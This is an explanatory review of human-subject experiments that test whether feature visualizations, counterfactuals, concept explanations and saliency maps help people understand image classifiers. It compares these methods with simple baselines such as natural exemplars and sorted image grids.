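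Synthetic images also activate units about ten times as strongly as natural exemplars do. To remove this difference, Borowski and colleagues stopped the program once the synthetic image matched the activation of the natural ones. They did not test these images on participants, but they report that the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so matching the activations would probably not have made synthetic images more helpful.

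### Different paths through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, propose an explanation for the advantage of natural images. A network may process a synthetic image very differently from a photograph, even if both excite the same unit. The pattern a person sees in the synthetic image may then be missing from the photographs that excite the unit.

To test this, they used the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". For every earlier layer, they measured how similar the pattern of activations was for two images, using a rank correlation (r). They compared pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs consisting of a photograph and a synthetic image for the same class. They then put the last of these on a common scale:

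similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A value of 1 means the network processes the synthetic cat and a cat photograph as similarly as it processes two cat photographs. A value of 0 means it processes them no more similarly than it processes an airplane photograph and a cat photograph. For example, if the correlation is 0.50 for two cat photographs, 0.30 for a cat and an airplane, and 0.32 for a cat and the synthetic image, the similarity is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

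The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image of a cat need not have the same edges and colors as a real one. But the similarity was also low in middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects.

To test whether synthetic images fail this check only because they look unlike anything in the training data, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two same-class photographs from these collections far more similarly than a photograph and a synthetic image. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the difference.

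The researchers also built networks in which the separation is complete. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximization produces a donut. They added a small classifier whose output z is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. If d is the activation of an existing donut unit, q that of a feather unit, and k a number at least as large as both, the new unit computes:

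max(0, d − kz) + max(0, q + kz − k)

Only the second term, q, remains for a photograph, where z is 1, and only the first term, d, remains for a synthetic image, where z is 0. After the researchers altered every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Ordinary networks aren't designed with such a switch, but the example shows that a synthetic image can be entirely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs.

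Geirhos and colleagues also proved that activation maximization cannot be reliable for networks in general, even when it finds the true maximum. For example, two units might take a single number as input, such as the brightness of a gray square from 0 to 1, and both have an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. One stays at 0 until medium gray and then climbs to 1. The other climbs to 1 by medium gray and stays there. Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell the units apart, although medium gray produces 0 in one and 1 in the other. The safest guess for medium gray is 0.5, which is wrong by half the range for both units, and a person could have made that guess without knowing which images produce the extremes.

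The proof extends this argument to neural networks. Any rule a person uses to interpret the extreme images will fail for some other network that has the same extreme images. Guarantees require strong additional information, such as the fact that the activation is a linear function of a single number.

Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this proof and the 82 percent accuracy that people achieved with synthetic images, because the proof concerns guarantees. A person's way of reading the images may suit one unit, but it will mislead them about some other possible unit, and people have no known way of telling in advance which kind they are looking at. The task in the experiments was also easier than the one in the proof, since it used two photographs with extreme activations instead of arbitrary ones. The researchers leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units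 that suit human viewers. The experiments suggest that it often does, at least for extreme photographs.

The proof can't explain why natural exemplars do better than synthetic images because, according to the researchers, it applies to both. Knowing which few photographs excite a unit most does not determine how it responds to the rest. Only the finding about processing paths distinguishes the two methods. Natural exemplars pass that check by definition because they are photographs, but this does not show that they reveal what a unit responds to.

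The evidence that different paths cause people's errors is still indirect. The check covered ten classes in the last layer of one network, while Borowski and colleagues tested units in earlier layers. It also did not test whether people do better with synthetic images that the network processes more like photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues tested a related prediction, that units which behave more like straight-line functions should be easier for people to understand. They ran activation maximization from photographs that strongly activate a unit and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Across 84 units of Inception V1, people scored higher on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). A measure of how far the whole path departed from a straight line showed no such relationship. The researchers call the evidence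 preliminary.

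## Newer synthetic images and the covered-patch test

The main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond, and choosing between two whole photographs does not test this. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) illustrates the argument with several units. Judging by the photographs, one unit responds to baseballs, another to animal faces and a third to clouds, but the synthetic images suggest that they respond to stripes, snouts and fluffiness, respectively.

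If the argument is right, synthetic images should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activation. For example, if a unit responds to the stitching on a baseball, a person who knows this will expect the activation to fall when a patch hides the stitching and to stay high when the patch hides only white leather. A person who believes the unit responds to baseballs can't say which part of the ball matters.

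### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, turned this idea into an experiment. For each unit, they took a photograph that activates it very strongly and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch with sides 40 percent as long as the photograph's. A program tried every position for the patch and kept the two that left the unit's activation lowest and highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. In the example from the instructions, the unit responds to birds and the photograph shows a bird and a dog, so the correct choice is the copy in which the patch covers the dog.

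The test used 18 randomly chosen units from nine layers of Inception V1. One group of participants saw no reference images. The other four groups saw nine for each unit:

- synthetic images from Olah's method
- natural exemplars
- a mixture of five natural exemplars and four synthetic images
- natural exemplars with everything blurred except the square that matters most to the unit

The researchers recruited 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analyzed the answers of the 250 who passed their quality checks, 50 in each group. Without reference images, people were correct 60 ± 3 percent of the time (margins are two standard errors), compared with 67 ± 4 percent with synthetic images and 66 to 67 percent with the other three kinds. All four groups with reference images did significantly better than the group without, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Zimmermann and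 colleagues report 68 percent for synthetic images in the published abstract but 67 in their results section and on their project page; 67 is probably correct.

Synthetic images therefore removed about 7 of every 40 errors, a normalized gain of 0.18, and natural exemplars did about as well. Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because only people with reference images had to answer a full block of four practice trials correctly, within five attempts, before they could continue. The group without reference images may have kept more people who were careless or confused.

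The large lead that natural exemplars had in the earlier task (92 percent against 82) disappeared here. The use of crowd workers doesn't explain this, because when Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task on Mechanical Turk, with 130 people per condition, they found 84 percent with natural exemplars and 65 percent with synthetic images. Natural exemplars seem to be much better at showing which photographs excite a unit than at showing which part of a photograph does. That fits Olah's argument, but the argument also implies that synthetic images should have beaten natural ones in the new task, and they did not. The two may still differ, since the margins of error allow a true difference of about 5 or 6 points in either direction.

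### What people can guess without knowing the unit

Some of the 60 percent that people scored without reference images must come from the photographs themselves. To find out how far guesswork can go, Zimmermann and colleagues scored four mechanical strategies that ignore the unit:

- **Main object:** choose the copy that hides less of the most prominent object. Three of the researchers judged this by eye, and the strategy scored 63 percent.
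- **Contrast:** choose the copy whose patch covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. This also scored 63 percent.
- **Image center:** choose the copy whose patch lies farther from the center.
- **Predicted gaze:** choose the copy whose patch covers the area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human eye movements.

The last two scored lower than the first two. Reference images of any kind put people only about 4 points ahead of a rule that uses no information about the unit. The main-object strategy might deserve a higher score, because about a third of the photographs had no clear main object and the researchers counted those as coin flips. When they took a majority vote of the three judges, the strategy reached 70 percent, more than participants averaged with any reference images. But a majority vote has an advantage over single participants because it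 cancels out individual mistakes.

The researchers could compare participants' choices answer by answer with three of the strategies, and the choices agreed most with the predicted-gaze strategy. People may therefore have tended to pick whichever copy left the eye-catching part visible.

The test may also have been too hard to separate good explanations from mediocre ones. The partly blurred exemplars highlighted the important region, yet people did no better with them. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. For some units, neither the reference images nor the test photographs made clear what the unit responds to. In some photographs, the two patches had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size also can't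 precisely cover an irregular feature. The experiment is good evidence that Olah's images do not give people precise knowledge of causes, but even a better method might have scored only a few points higher.

### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

Researchers have since tried to make synthetic images clearer, mostly by making them more like photographs. *Feature Visualization* had already warned that strong constraints, which make images more realistic and more relevant to real use, may also bring back the misleading correlations that images with few constraints avoid.

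Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that Olah's method fails on newer, deeper networks because it fills the images with far more fine detail than photographs contain. Their method, MACO, prevents this with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Olah's method adjusts both. MACO sets the magnitudes r to their average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases φ:

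φ* = arg max f(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image and f is the unit's activation. Fine detail can then be no stronger than in an average photograph. Fel and colleagues adjusted the phases because vision experiments show that people recognize objects mainly by phase. The method can also produce a mask that fades out the parts of the image that mattered least during the optimization.

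Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a modified covered-patch task. They analyzed the answers of 174 people, who each judged 57 pairs of images. The units came from the output layers of three networks, where each unit stands for a known class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". One group saw Olah's images, another saw MACO images with the mask, a third saw MACO images without it, and a fourth saw no reference images.

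MACO helped people predict which copy activates the unit more. Compared with no images, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right 60 percent of the time without images would be right about 75 percent of the time with the mask and 79 percent without it. People did significantly better with MACO than with Olah's images, which were not significantly better than no images.

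The study had no group that saw natural exemplars, so it does not show that MACO is better than photographs. It also left out an even simpler baseline, the class name. People who know that a unit stands for "peacock" can guess that covering the peacock will lower the unit's activation. MACO's advantage over a blank space may therefore come largely from telling people the class.

In a pilot study with 42 people that used the original patch placement, participants who saw no reference images were correct 83 percent of the time, because the patch in the correct copy often covered only background. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that patch onto a different object or another part of the same one. Scores depend so much on patch placement that they are not comparable across covered-patch studies.

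### VITAL: imitating the activations of real images

Görgün and colleagues went further toward realism with VITAL (2025). The method starts with about 50 real images of a class or, for a unit inside the network, 50 image patches that strongly activate it. It records the activations these images produce in several layers, then adjusts a synthetic image to produce similar activations instead of maximizing the unit's activation.

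The program compares two images by sorting each channel's activations from lowest to highest and averaging the squared differences. Suppose a channel that detects eyes has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 9 at four positions in a typical photograph, and 0, 8, 9 and 9 in a synthetic image crowded with eyes. The average squared difference is (0² + 8² + 8² + 0²)/4 = 32, and the program can reduce it by removing the surplus eyes. This discourages the repetitive patterns of older methods. Sorting discards the positions, so the synthetic image can lose the arrangement of the parts, and the researchers report some unrealistic structures.

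Imitating real images could also bring back the problem that synthetic images were supposed to solve. If most of the patches for a beak unit contain grass, the program may add grass to the synthetic image. For units inside the network, the researchers therefore weight each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so irrelevant background has little effect.

VITAL's main user study had 58 participants and three parts. Participants rated how well synthetic images matched a class name, then how well synthetic images for an inner unit matched real patches that strongly activate it. In the third part, they described an image in their own words, and software compared the description with the class name. VITAL did better than older synthetic methods in all three parts.

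None of these parts asked people to predict an activation. The second part used natural exemplars as the standard for judging the synthetic images, not as a competing explanation. This standard favors VITAL, which is designed to imitate such exemplars. It would also penalize an image that correctly isolated a cause, since a picture of only stitching doesn't look much like a row of baseballs.

In a second study, Görgün and colleagues gave 42 people a covered-patch task on four class units and nine inner units of a ResNet-50. The study included DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of a network's activations but cannot make images for inner units.

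| Images shown | Correct on class units | Correct on inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Olah's method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

For inner units, the percentages correspond to 120 correct answers out of 126 with VITAL and 112 with MACO. Even if every answer were independent, that difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.06). Again, no group saw natural exemplars, and no group worked without reference images. People in Fel and colleagues' pilot reached 83 percent without reference images, so much of the accuracy in this table may come from the test photographs. Natural exemplars would have been an especially easy baseline to add, because VITAL needs a set of them to make its image.

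### Feature accentuation: starting from a photograph

*Feature accentuation* is the only one of the three newer methods whose developers tested it against natural exemplars, and people did slightly better with it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) addresses a different question from the other two papers. Instead of asking what a unit responds to in general, the researchers ask what it responds to in one particular photograph. The program starts from that photograph, x₀, and exaggerates whatever excites the unit:

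x* = arg max [f(x) − λ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖]

The first term is the unit's activation. The second penalizes moving away from the original photograph, where g(x) is the activations in an early layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The photograph hardly changes if λ is too high, and it drifts toward an ordinary synthetic image if λ is too low. The researchers measure the distance in an early layer because comparing pixels left faint patterns all over the picture, while comparing late layers allowed new objects to appear.

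The researchers used a test like that of Geirhos and colleagues and found that the network processes accentuated images of a class in much the same way as photographs of that class. But the method can still mislead, because accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana produced bus-like features even though the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. They therefore recommend a mask that shows the changes only where the original photograph already activated the unit.

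The human experiment covered 50 units in a middle layer of Inception V1. For each unit, the researchers chose a target, a piece of a photograph that strongly activates the unit. Participants chose which of two other pieces also strongly activates it. Both pieces produced activations in that layer similar to the target's, but one activated the unit strongly and the other not at all. One group saw the accentuated target as the explanation, one saw the single natural exemplar with the highest activation, and one saw no explanation. The paper reports 298 participants, but its group sizes add up to 293.

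People were correct 50.3 percent of the time without an explanation, 55.9 percent with the natural exemplar and 58.4 percent with the accentuated image. *Feature Accentuation* reports the accentuated image's 2.5-point advantage over the exemplar as significant (p = 0.021), but also gives standard errors of about 5 points for each accuracy, which seem far too large for such a small difference to be significant. The p-value and the standard errors could both be right if the p-value reflects variation between participants and the standard errors reflect variation between units. In that case, the advantage may not extend beyond these 50 units.

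The natural exemplar was also at a disadvantage. From the 1,000 pieces that activated each unit most, the researchers chose the target least similar to the exemplar, to test cases that the top exemplar explains poorly. Participants saw only one exemplar, whereas Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better with nine than with one. The experiment therefore suggests that an accentuated image can explain an unusual photograph slightly better than one unrelated exemplar. A stronger baseline would be several real images that resemble the target and activate the unit. Such images are easy to find, since the researchers' program had already searched the dataset for one such image to use as the correct answer in each trial.

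## Counterfactuals and discovered concepts against a sorted grid of images

Real photographs are a simple baseline for explaining a unit. The closest equivalent for a whole classifier is a set of images arranged by the classifier's output, like the sorted grid of Peekies and Stretchies. Sixt and colleagues tested whether people learned more about that classifier from counterfactuals or automatically discovered concepts than from the grid.

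### Animals with planted biases

Schuessler and colleagues invented the animals because people bring their own knowledge to pictures of familiar things. In one earlier study, some participants started reasoning about horse-riding equipment. Nobody has expectations about how a classifier should recognize a Peeky, and people can learn to tell the two animals apart within minutes.

A program draws each picture from a short list of numbers, which researchers can change one at a time. The number for leg position runs from 0 (inward) to 1 (outward). Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values of 0.48 or higher, so a value between 0.48 and 0.52 could belong to either animal.

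Sixt and colleagues planted two biases in the training pictures, patterns that a classifier can use in addition to leg position. In the color bias, Stretchies tend to be red and Peekies blue, which helps the classifier with animals whose leg position is ambiguous. The bias fades as leg position becomes clearer, so it is hard to notice when looking through the pictures.

The shape bias, by contrast, appears only in clear animals, where Peekies consist mostly of cubes and Stretchies mostly of rounded blocks. Shape is random among the ambiguous animals, so it gives a classifier no information that the legs don't already provide. The network still learned to use shape, though less than color.

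To measure how much the network relied on each attribute, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the predicted class flipped and the median size of the change in the logit. They also fitted a straight line from the change in the attribute to the change in the logit and calculated R², the share of the variation in the logit that the line explains.

R² separates a consistent influence from a random one. Suppose increasing an animal's redness by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 raises the logit by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. A straight line fits these changes perfectly, so R² is 1. If changing the background by the same amounts moves the logit by +0.5, −0.6 and +0.5, R² is 0, even though each change has a noticeable effect.

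| Attribute | Predictions that flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal color | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bend of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Background color | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The background moves the logit almost as far as block shape does, but in no consistent direction, so it counts as irrelevant.

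### Three displays of one classifier

Each display contained 50 pictures, so that no group had more images to learn from than another. The sorted grid had ten rows and five columns, and each column covered a fifth of the logit values. The pictures in a row were unrelated, so people had to notice for themselves what the pictures in a column had in common.

The counterfactual display used the same columns, but each row showed a single animal, altered to produce the logit for each column. A viewer could see what changed across the row.

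To make these pictures, Sixt and colleagues used an invertible neural network, in which every step from the picture to the final features can also run backward. The forward part, φ, turns a picture x into a list of features, z = φ(x). A linear classifier then computes the logit:

f(x) = wᵀz + b

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and wᵀz means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. To change the logit, the program adds a multiple α of the weights to the features. The logit changes by:

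Δy = αwᵀw

Suppose there are only two features, with w = (1, 2), b = 0 and z = (0.5, −1). The logit is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −1.5. To raise it to +1.5, the program needs a change of 3. Since wᵀw = 1² + 2² = 5, α must be 3/5 = 0.6. The new features are (0.5 + 0.6 × 1, −1 + 0.6 × 2) = (1.1, 0.2), and their logit is 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5. Running the network backward from these features gives the counterfactual picture:

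x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Moving along w changes the logit more than moving the same distance in any other direction. Many other methods need a separate image generator, which may not match the classifier's own features. An invertible network avoids this problem because the same network classifies the picture and generates the altered one. The researchers also trained it to produce realistic pictures when run backward. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) describes a similar method for invertible classifiers that are already trained.

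The third display showed concepts that an algorithm had discovered in layer 342, about halfway through the network. At this layer, the network represents each picture as 64 lists of activations, one for each position. Matrix factorization approximates each list as a combination of the same few patterns, which are the concepts. For example, if one pattern is (2, 1, 3) and the activations at a position are (4, 2, 6), the concept is present there with strength 2.

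Sixt and colleagues extracted ten concepts and kept the five that correlated most with the logit. Each concept took up two rows of five pictures, with the concept's region highlighted. People had to work out what a concept meant by comparing the highlighted regions.

Even the best of these concepts correlated only weakly with the classifier's output. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, and the highest accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the logit. The researchers also had to adapt the method, which normally works with activations that are never negative. The results therefore apply to this version of concept discovery on this network and may not hold for a version that finds more informative concepts.

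### What people found

Before comparing the displays, Sixt and colleagues checked that the sorted grid left room for improvement. They recruited 50 people and analyzed the answers of 43. Of these, 86 percent recognized that leg position mattered, 74 percent that shape did, and only 49 percent that color did. Shape was not significantly harder to identify than leg position.

The researchers preregistered two hypotheses for the main study. They expected people to do better with counterfactuals than with the grid, because the strips draw attention to what changes, and worse with concepts, because highlighting a region cannot separate attributes that occupy the same place, such as an animal's color and shape.

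Participants had an academic degree, watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers replaced 145 respondents who failed a test twice, skipped a video or broke another preset rule. After reading the written answers of the 240 people who completed the study, the researchers kept 192 participants.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Sorted grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
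|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal color | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background color | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concept group did much worse than the grid group (P < 0.001), as predicted. The predicted advantage of counterfactuals over the grid was not significant, but the results varied considerably by attribute. People identified leg position and color more often with counterfactuals, but judged the background correctly more often with the grid. Shape and posture showed no significant difference.

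The researchers did not preregister the tests for individual attributes, but they did correct them for multiple comparisons. The corrected P-values for color and background were both 0.033, so either result could easily weaken in a replication. The researchers report P < 0.001 for leg position, which seems too low for 62 of 62 correct answers against 61 of 71. An exact test gives about 0.002 even before correction, although the advantage would still be significant after correction.

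### Why people drew the wrong conclusions from concepts

People who learn nothing from a display should be right about half the time. The concept group was right only 32 percent of the time, and most of its members gave the wrong answer on every attribute. Something about the display misled them. They were not just calling everything irrelevant, since 81 percent said that the background mattered, while 68 percent said that color did not.

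The written answers suggest that many participants misread the highlighting. Across the study, 38 people expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently. One person in the concept group would have accepted leg position as relevant if just the legs and the nearby spine had been highlighted, but wrote that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted." Another noted that a highlighted animal could mean that color, shape or rotation mattered.

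The layer's 8-by-8 resolution probably made this worse, because each position covers a large part of the picture. A highlight on an animal can therefore spill onto the background, which could explain why so many people thought the background mattered. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The grid caused different mistakes. Many participants used its certainty labels, but 14 were confused when an animal with clearly inward or outward legs appeared in the "unsure" column. Others ruled out color as soon as they saw an exception, such as a blue Stretchy. Most people who reasoned this way missed the color bias, whichever group they were in. A classifier that combines several attributes will produce many such exceptions, because the legs can easily outweigh the color.

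Counterfactual strips may make exceptions less distracting because they show the same animal becoming redder or bluer as the logit changes. One participant in that group described the color bias roughly correctly, noting that Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies pink, but not always.

### The background error

Thirteen of the 62 people shown counterfactuals said the background mattered, compared with 3 of the 71 shown the grid. The background did change along the strips, and 21 people reported seeing this in their written answers. Twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant, while nine decided the change was too small to matter. Another 29 saw no change and called the background irrelevant.

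To measure how much each attribute changed in the counterfactual strips, Sixt and colleagues trained another network to predict the attributes from a picture, using an unbiased version of the dataset. On average, leg position varied by 0.66 within a strip, block shape by 0.62, animal color by 0.44 and background color by 0.045. So the background color did change, by about a tenth as much as the animal color.

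A counterfactual produces the intended logit, but it doesn't show how much each visible change contributed. Adding a multiple of w to the features can alter parts of the image that have no systematic influence on the output. People then have to decide which changes are large enough to matter.

The size of a change in the strips is also not a reliable guide to how much an attribute matters to the model. Block shape changed almost as much as leg position, although leg position affects the logit far more. Participants only had to call an attribute relevant or irrelevant, so the study could not show whether they overestimated the importance of shape.

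Later methods are designed to limit the number of visible changes. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) that a clear change to one feature is easier to understand than faint changes to many. Their method, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), penalizes changed pixels and repeatedly restores parts of the image to their original state. If it makes a second counterfactual for the same image, it blocks the changes used in the first. For example, if a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, SCE might remove the bow tie in one counterfactual and the hat in the next.

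The smallest change that flips a classifier's output may rely on a quirk that affects only very similar images. SCE therefore uses a second network in its search, which it trains to imitate the classifier but respond more smoothly to changes.

Removing faint background changes should prevent the mistake that Sixt and colleagues observed. But Bender and colleagues evaluated SCE with software measures and by using it to repair models, so their results don't show whether it helps people understand a classifier.

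### What the overall tie conceals

Accuracy with counterfactuals and with the grid differed by 3.7 points on average, and an equivalence test would not rule out a useful benefit. Counterfactuals raised accuracy by 14 points for leg position and 23 for color but lowered it by 17 for the background.

The average therefore depends on which attributes the researchers chose to ask about. Without the background question, people would have scored 86 percent with counterfactuals and 77 percent with the grid. If the researchers had asked about more irrelevant attributes that shift slightly in the strips, the grid could have come out ahead.

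Part of the pattern may also come from people being more willing to call attributes relevant when they saw counterfactuals. They did so for 91 percent of the relevant attributes and 25 percent of the irrelevant ones, compared with 79 and 17 percent for people who saw the grid. The gap between the two rates was similar, at 66 points with counterfactuals and 62 with the grid. A display that draws attention to every change could raise both rates without making people much better at telling the two kinds of attribute apart.

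Chance differences between groups matter too. People with the sorted grid averaged 73.4 percent in the preliminary study and 80.8 percent in the main one. The grid and the questions were the same in both studies, so this 7-point difference must come from the people, the particular pictures or chance. It is twice the difference between the grid and counterfactuals.

The study shows that the choice of display should depend on what a person needs to know. For someone looking for a hidden bias, the better detection of color could justify building an invertible network. Someone who wants to avoid false alarms about the background would do better with the grid, which is also much easier to make. Both conclusions come from one classifier with one set of biases, and a more obvious color bias might have been just as easy to find in the grid.

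### Named concepts against ten example images

Participants in the concept group had to guess what each concept represented. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested concepts that already had names, such as "bed" and "sofa", to explain a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

Each explanation was a list of concepts with weights. A program found the weights by learning to predict the classifier's output from the objects people had labeled in photographs. Adding the weights of the concepts in a new photograph gives a score for each scene, and the scene with the highest score is the predicted output. In one of the paper's examples, the score for "bedroom" rises by 4.2 for a bed and 0.8 for a window, and falls by 1.3 for a sofa. If a photograph has all three, they add 4.2 + 0.8 − 1.3 = 3.7 to the score. A person who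 overlooks the bed gets −0.5 instead and may predict the wrong scene.

The researchers recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts they saw in each photograph, and the interface calculated the scores for four possible scenes. The fourth group saw ten example images that the classifier labels as a given scene. Everyone then chose which of the four scenes the classifier would predict, so random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time.

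| Explanation | Correct predictions | Concepts recognized | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |
| Ten example images | 60.0% | not applicable | 11.6 seconds |

People given longer lists of concepts took more time and overlooked more of the concepts, and their predictions were no better. With 32 concepts, they spent four times as long on each photograph as people given example images, and the two groups' scores differed by 3.6 points.

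The test favored concepts in two ways. The researchers used only photographs for which recognizing every concept correctly guaranteed the right answer. They also measured the concept groups' accuracy by the scene with the highest score rather than the answers people chose. The concept results therefore combine human recognition with a computer's arithmetic, while the example group had to make the prediction unaided.

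Despite these advantages, the data do not establish a benefit. The standard deviation of accuracy was 23.9 points for 8 concepts and 30.2 for example images. If these figures describe differences between participants, with 25 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 10 points in favor of the examples to 20 in favor of the concepts. No group worked without an explanation, so the study also did not measure how much the examples helped.

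The explanations themselves may also be wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same classifier with two sets of labeled photographs and got very different results. For "hockey arena", one explanation included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink, while the other listed a plaything and a road. They also found that the concepts were usually harder for a network to learn than the scenes. If a toilet is harder to recognize than a bathroom, the classifier may not be recognizing bathrooms by their toilets. People who applied such a list of concepts perfectly could still misunderstand what the classifier relies on.

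### Later studies with other baselines

Sixt and colleagues published their dataset, classifier and study materials so that others could try to beat the sorted grid. They estimated that comparing one new method with it would cost about £1,400. But the most similar later studies used other baselines.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a highlighted region really supports a concept. The method finds the few features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then blurs parts of the image until one of those features switches off. This gives better evidence than a highlight alone, but blurring a region affects everything in it, so the method would still have difficulty separating a Peeky's color from its shape.

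Geng and colleagues tested VisionLogic with 465 people, who studied images with explanations and then predicted a model's output on new images. People did significantly better with VisionLogic than with two older concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, on two of three tasks. But ACE was little or no better than the baseline on those two tasks. People averaged 68.7 percent with ACE and 68.2 percent with the baseline when predicting whether the model would answer "husky" or "wolf", and 85.5 percent with ACE and 89.0 percent with the baseline for otters and beavers. On the third task, which used two kinds of fox, no method did better than the baseline.

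In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit from selecting and grouping real images. They tested two algorithms that search for sets of similar images on which a model often fails. Fifteen participants looked at these sets and described the kind of image the model failed on, such as stop signs in snow. The baseline was a random sample of images the model had gotten wrong.

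The researchers checked each description by finding new images that matched it and measuring the model's accuracy on them. Participants were more likely to write a correct description when an algorithm had grouped the images. But a set that looked coherent did not reliably lead to a correct description, and different people often described the same set differently.

The result suggests that a good arrangement of ordinary images can help people understand a model. It does not show that the algorithms would beat a sorted grid, because the random sample was unsorted and contained only errors. Participants could not compare those errors with images the model had handled correctly, as people can when a grid covers the whole range of outputs.

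## Saliency maps against no map and sham maps

Saliency maps are among the most common explanations for image classifiers. Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that one method, Grad-CAM, had more than 20,000 citations. Some studies use saliency maps as a baseline, so it also matters for those studies whether the maps help people more than the image alone.

### How a program computes the map

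The simplest map uses the gradient, as activation maximization does, but leaves the picture unchanged. Let f(x) be the network's score for a class, such as the logit for "husky". The map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel:

plain gradient = |∂f/∂x|

The map can mislead because the gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose a picture has two pixels, a and b, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1, and the score is:

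f = 10 · min(a, 0.5) + 2b

Pixel a raises the score until its brightness reaches 0.5, and further brightness adds nothing. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, a contributes 5 points to the score and b contributes 1. But the gradient is 0 for a and 2 for b, so the map marks only b.

Plain gradient maps of real photographs also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the picture and averaging their gradients:

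SmoothGrad = average of ∂f/∂x over the noisy copies

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that the random fluctuations largely cancel while the main signal remains. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 pushes *a* below 0.5 in about 31 percent of the copies, where its gradient is 10. The average gradient for *a* is therefore about 3.1, while the gradient for *b* stays at 2, so the map now marks *a* more strongly than *b*.

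Integrated gradients start from a reference picture x₀, usually black, and brighten it gradually until it becomes the real one. The program averages the gradients along the way and multiplies them by each pixel's total change:

integrated gradients = (x − x₀) · average of ∂f/∂x between x₀ and x

Pixel a has a gradient of 10 for the first five sixths of the way and 0 after that, so its average gradient is 8.33 and its attribution is 0.6 × 8.33 = 5. Pixel b's attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The two attributions add up to 6, the difference between the picture's score and the black picture's.

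Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer of the network, where each channel k is a small grid of activations, Aₖ. The program averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative results to zero:

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

If two channels have weights of 2 and −1, a position with activations of 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A position with activations of 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Grad-CAM then stretches the small grid to the size of the picture, which is why its maps show soft blobs instead of fine detail.

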